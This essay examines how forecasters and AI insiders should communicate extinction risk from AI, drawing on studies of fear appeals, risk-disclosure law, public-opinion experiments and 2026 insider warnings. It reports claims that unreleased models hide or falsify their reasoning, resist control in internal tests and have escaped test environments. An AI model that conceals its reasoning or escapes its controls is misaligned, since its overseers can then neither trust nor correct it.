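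Forecasters seem to help the public by stating their probability prominently. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked students to decide whether to salt icy roads, using forecasts that were sometimes wrong. The students trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions when the forecasts included a probability. Making false alarms slightly rarer helped much less. Forecasters can also protect themselves by writing down beforehand what they would conclude from an uneventful 2027.

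Predicting a date that turns out to be wrong can hurt people besides the forecaster. Bostrom notes that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. A run of confident, mistaken predictions could therefore drive away the researchers who might have found the mistakes. But if AI does cause a disaster in 2030 and the experts who expected it kept quiet, people will want to know why, and they may be slow to trust those experts afterwards.

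### Fear, fatalism and violence

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, and found that fear appeals usually work. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a random person who saw the frightening message had about a 58% chance of being more persuaded than a random person who didn't. Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Fear appeals worked better when they also described something people could do.

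Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2013. They accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and how capable people felt of dealing with it, and very few qualified. In these, the threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could do something effective about it. Smokers can respond to a warning by quitting, but someone who reads about superintelligence has no similar way to stop an AI company. The health research therefore comes mostly from situations where fear appeals are more likely to work than they are with AI.

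For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger gave about 1,200 Americans either a fearful, a hopeful or a mixed article about extinction from AI, or a neutral comparison. The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, even though they found it less credible. It also had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful article did more to increase support for regulation in general, partly because it persuaded readers that regulation could work. Fear and hope both made people more likely to look for information and talk about the risk. The frightened readers didn't respond with fatalism, at least not straight away. Roniger warns that some of the analysis was exploratory and that the articles differed in more than their emotional tone.

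Experiments like this can't show whether warnings lead to extreme acts, because such acts are too rare. If a warning reached 100 million people and made one in ten million of them violent, that would be 10 people. An experiment with 10,000 participants would have only about a one in a thousand chance of including even one such person.

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat that, according to press reports, involved a former member of the protest group Stop AI. The group said it had already broken with him and remained committed to nonviolence. Outsiders cannot tell how much a forecast contributed to his thinking.

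Violence makes sense to someone who believes AI will kill everyone only if they also believe violence would prevent it. That second belief is almost certainly false. Several companies in at least two countries are building advanced AI, and an attack on one would leave the others working and discredit everyone who wants to stop them lawfully. Forecasters can say this plainly and often. The larger their audience and the more certain they claim to be, the more reason they have to say it, because someone who has heard that death is 99% likely may feel they have nothing to lose.

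### What the public has a right to know

In 2015 the UK Supreme Court decided the case of Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman whose doctor had not warned her of a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor thought that most women who heard the figure would ask for a caesarean, which she didn't think was in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left severely disabled. The court ruled that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, so a doctor can't withhold it merely because she disapproves of what the patient will choose.

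People who would keep quiet about AI for the public's own good are reasoning somewhat like Montgomery's doctor. But she had a duty to one patient, she knew the risk from many previous births, and the patient had an alternative. A reader can't opt out of advanced AI, and nobody has a record of earlier cases. The comparison fits AI companies best because they are creating the risk, and manufacturers normally have to warn people about dangers they know of. An independent forecaster has a weaker duty, closer to that of a bystander who thinks he smells gas.

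Citizens also need to know about a danger before they can act on it together. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that politicians in democracies respond to what voters care about, and that institutions and lobbyists have more influence over policy when voters don't care much. About 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, asked roughly 10,000 people in five countries which problems mattered most, AI ranked low.

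Those polls also weaken the argument that staying silent is kind, since many of the people it would protect are already worried. Silence can leave them alone with the worry, like the woman whose therapist treated her fear as irrational. This is a good reason to speak honestly with anyone who asks, but a weaker one for broadcasting the forecast to people who haven't asked.

### What happens when people hear the case

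Critics often object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. *Nature* made this objection in a 2023 editorial, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answered that people can care about both. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. Each person saw five news items about extinction, five about present harms such as bias, five about AI's benefits, or none.

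The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had seen. In one experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the next experiment. Reading five headlines once is much less exposure than years of coverage, but the simple version of the objection looks wrong.

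*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the attention of officials and funders could still shift even if the public's doesn't. There isn't much sign that it has. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that California's governor signed several laws against deepfakes and other current problems during the debate about extinction.

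A live event can change people's views much more than headlines do. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and the physicist Greg Kestin asked him questions and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event when asked how likely AI is to cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies continue largely unimpeded.

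| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose by only about 6 points. Nobody recorded how anxious the audience felt, and there was no comparison group. People who come to a lecture with that title are also unusual. Half of them chose the 40–60% range or higher before Soares had spoken.

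The newcomers' reaction is slightly awkward for the argument from democracy. All the groups began with similar estimates, but after about an hour, the people who knew least tended to give the highest ones, and their confidence had risen most. Catching up on arguments the others already knew may explain part of this, but that alone would probably have left them near the experts, not above them. Forecasters who want informed citizens should probably prefer an audience that also reads the opposing arguments.

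Persuading people of a danger may not lead them to act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues repeatedly asked 1,063 American adults which of 18 messages, on six themes, would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method forces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if all six would get people to sign. The respondents also only said what they would do. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on these issues.

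What people say about an issue may be a poor guide to what they do about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to change the views and behaviour of 14,779 people. The chatbots did both, getting people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but their effect on attitudes did not predict their effect on actions. The topics did not include human extinction from AI, but the result gives reason not to judge any campaign by how worried its audience becomes.

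*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to make a forecast vivid. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it in April 2025 as a story with two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone by about 2030. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told an interviewer the following month that he had read it. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that such attention leads to public action, because people are bad at imagining exponential growth and so find the story unrealistic.

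*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate experiment with 1,654 people, compared a factual report with emotional letters from an imagined person or child living in the future. The letters did no better than the report at increasing support for climate policies or willingness to donate, which raises doubt about whether vivid writing is more persuasive. A scenario can still be useful because its authors have to be specific, which makes their mistakes easier to find. For example, one critic criticized the statistical model behind the timeline in *AI 2027* in detail, and its authors accepted some of his corrections.

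The scenario also ran into most of the objections to speaking openly. It moved Hutchinson to tears. Its title gave a year that many readers took for the authors' median estimate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that stories like this are practically marketing for companies that want investors to believe AGI is near, and an official who reads about a race with China might decide to try to win it. But the authors showed the race ending in disaster, published their reasoning, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Apart from the title, this seems a fairly good way for forecasters to publish, if they are going to publish at all.

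### Private fear and public calm

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

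Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees tend to be the most worried. Marks was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views within five days, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

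If Coxon is right about what executives say in private, the case for openness is much stronger for them than for an ordinary forecaster. Hubinger's figure, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, which is five to ten times a 30-year-old's ordinary risk of death. A company whose leaders privately believe something like that and deliberately suggest otherwise is misleading the people it endangers. It may also be misleading investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and American law requires companies that do so to disclose material risks.

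Choosing calm words isn't always deceptive. An executive may feel frightened at night but think on reflection that the risk is small, and report that considered view. Coxon's evidence is what he heard colleagues say, which outsiders can't check. Marks's claim about senior staff would be easy to test with an anonymous survey that also reported how many people refused to answer.

Seymour replies that none of this hurts business. Nolan reports that Anthropic hoped for a valuation of up to about $2 trillion, so the warnings had evidently not frightened investors away. But this doesn't show that warnings cause high valuations. A company growing as fast as Anthropic might have been worth as much, or more, if its staff had kept quiet.

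In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) defends Coxon's sincerity but rejects his conclusions. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and says that many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, live in an atmosphere of almost religious intensity that distorts their forecasts. He also thinks the thread spread mainly because fear attracts attention. But he takes cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously, and thinks it is harmful to dismiss the whole subject on the grounds that those disasters haven't happened. His criticism is a reason for insiders to publish evidence along with their probabilities, since outsiders can't tell from a probability alone whether it is based on a secret test result or on talk among colleagues.

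VandeHei and Allen admitted that they couldn't verify or assess such vague warnings. They published them anyway because they thought legislators and officials should know what the people building AI expect, and because those people see models that nobody else does.

The same difficulty is more acute in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November that relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

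This warning was about systems that already exist, so the usual doubts about dates don't apply. The public's right to know is also harder to dispute, because a model can do damage even if it is never put on sale. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

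Two dozen sources are enough to show that there is a serious argument inside the two companies, but not how many of their thousands of employees hold the view. Anonymity protects people who might lose their jobs, but it prevents readers from judging who is speaking and what they have seen. Test results, or an outside inspector's summary of them, would be far more useful. Joe Benton, who used to work on safety at Anthropic, asked for greater transparency and independent safeguards when he spoke out in September, according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026). Information hazards limit what can be published, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help somebody repeat it, but whether and how often it escaped can usually be public.

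### Children, people in crisis, and something to do

Parents who expect AI to transform or end the world have to decide what to tell their children. The best-known evidence on talking frankly with children comes from families facing a far more certain loss. Ulrika Kreicbergs and colleagues asked Swedish parents who had lost a child to cancer whether they had talked with the child about death. None of the 147 who had done so regretted it, while 69 of the 258 who hadn't (27%) wished they had. But those children were dying, and many had probably sensed it. A healthy eight-year-old who has never thought about AI doesn't have the same need to talk about death. The study also measured only the parents' regret, so it doesn't show whether talking helped the children.

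Parents should probably answer the questions a child actually asks, truthfully and briefly. "Some people who know a lot about this are worried, and many people are working on it" is true and suits most ages. A median date probably doesn't help a child. But teenagers will see the forecasts online anyway, and are better off discussing them with an adult who can explain what a 10% chance means.

There is almost no evidence about people in crisis, because studies like Green's deliberately exclude them. Someone who has stopped sleeping or is thinking about suicide needs help with that from a doctor or a crisis line before any discussion of the forecast. Friends shouldn't lie if such a person asks what they believe, but they needn't volunteer a p(doom) or argue about timelines. In van Vliet's experiment, women felt better when the doctor in the film promised not to abandon the patient, and also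 when the doctor gave an explicit prognosis. Friends can promise not to abandon the person whatever they think about AI.

A public warning reaches all these people at once, so its author can't adapt it to each of them, but can at least be open about what they don't know. Hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Speakers often fear that admissions like this will make their audience trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, using subjects such as unemployment and migration. Giving a numerical range instead of a single figure reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty reduced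 it more. By that standard, "between 5% and 20%" is better than "honestly not sure" if the speaker has such a range in mind.

The order of topics may matter as well. The consultancy Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments, and only then catastrophe. Focus groups are small and the recommendation comes from a consultant, but it agrees with what Trippenbach and colleagues found. A forecaster who mainly fears extinction can follow it honestly as long as they go on to discuss extinction and don't present jobs as their main concern.

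Listeners also need something to do. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues used booklets about tetanus to try to frighten Yale students into getting vaccinated. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked, and a suggestion to work out when they could go. About 28% of these students got the injection, compared with 3% of those who had only read about the disease. The more frightening booklets made students more afraid but no more likely to get vaccinated. Each group had only about 30 students, but the results agree with later research on fear appeals.

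No single action protects a person from the risks of AI the way the injection protects against tetanus. Writing to a representative or joining a lawful campaign makes a person no safer unless many others do the same, and forecasters shouldn't suggest otherwise. They can still be as specific as the map was by naming the bill, the person to contact and the date of the vote. They can also tell people who have acted, or don't want to, that they are free to stop following the news.
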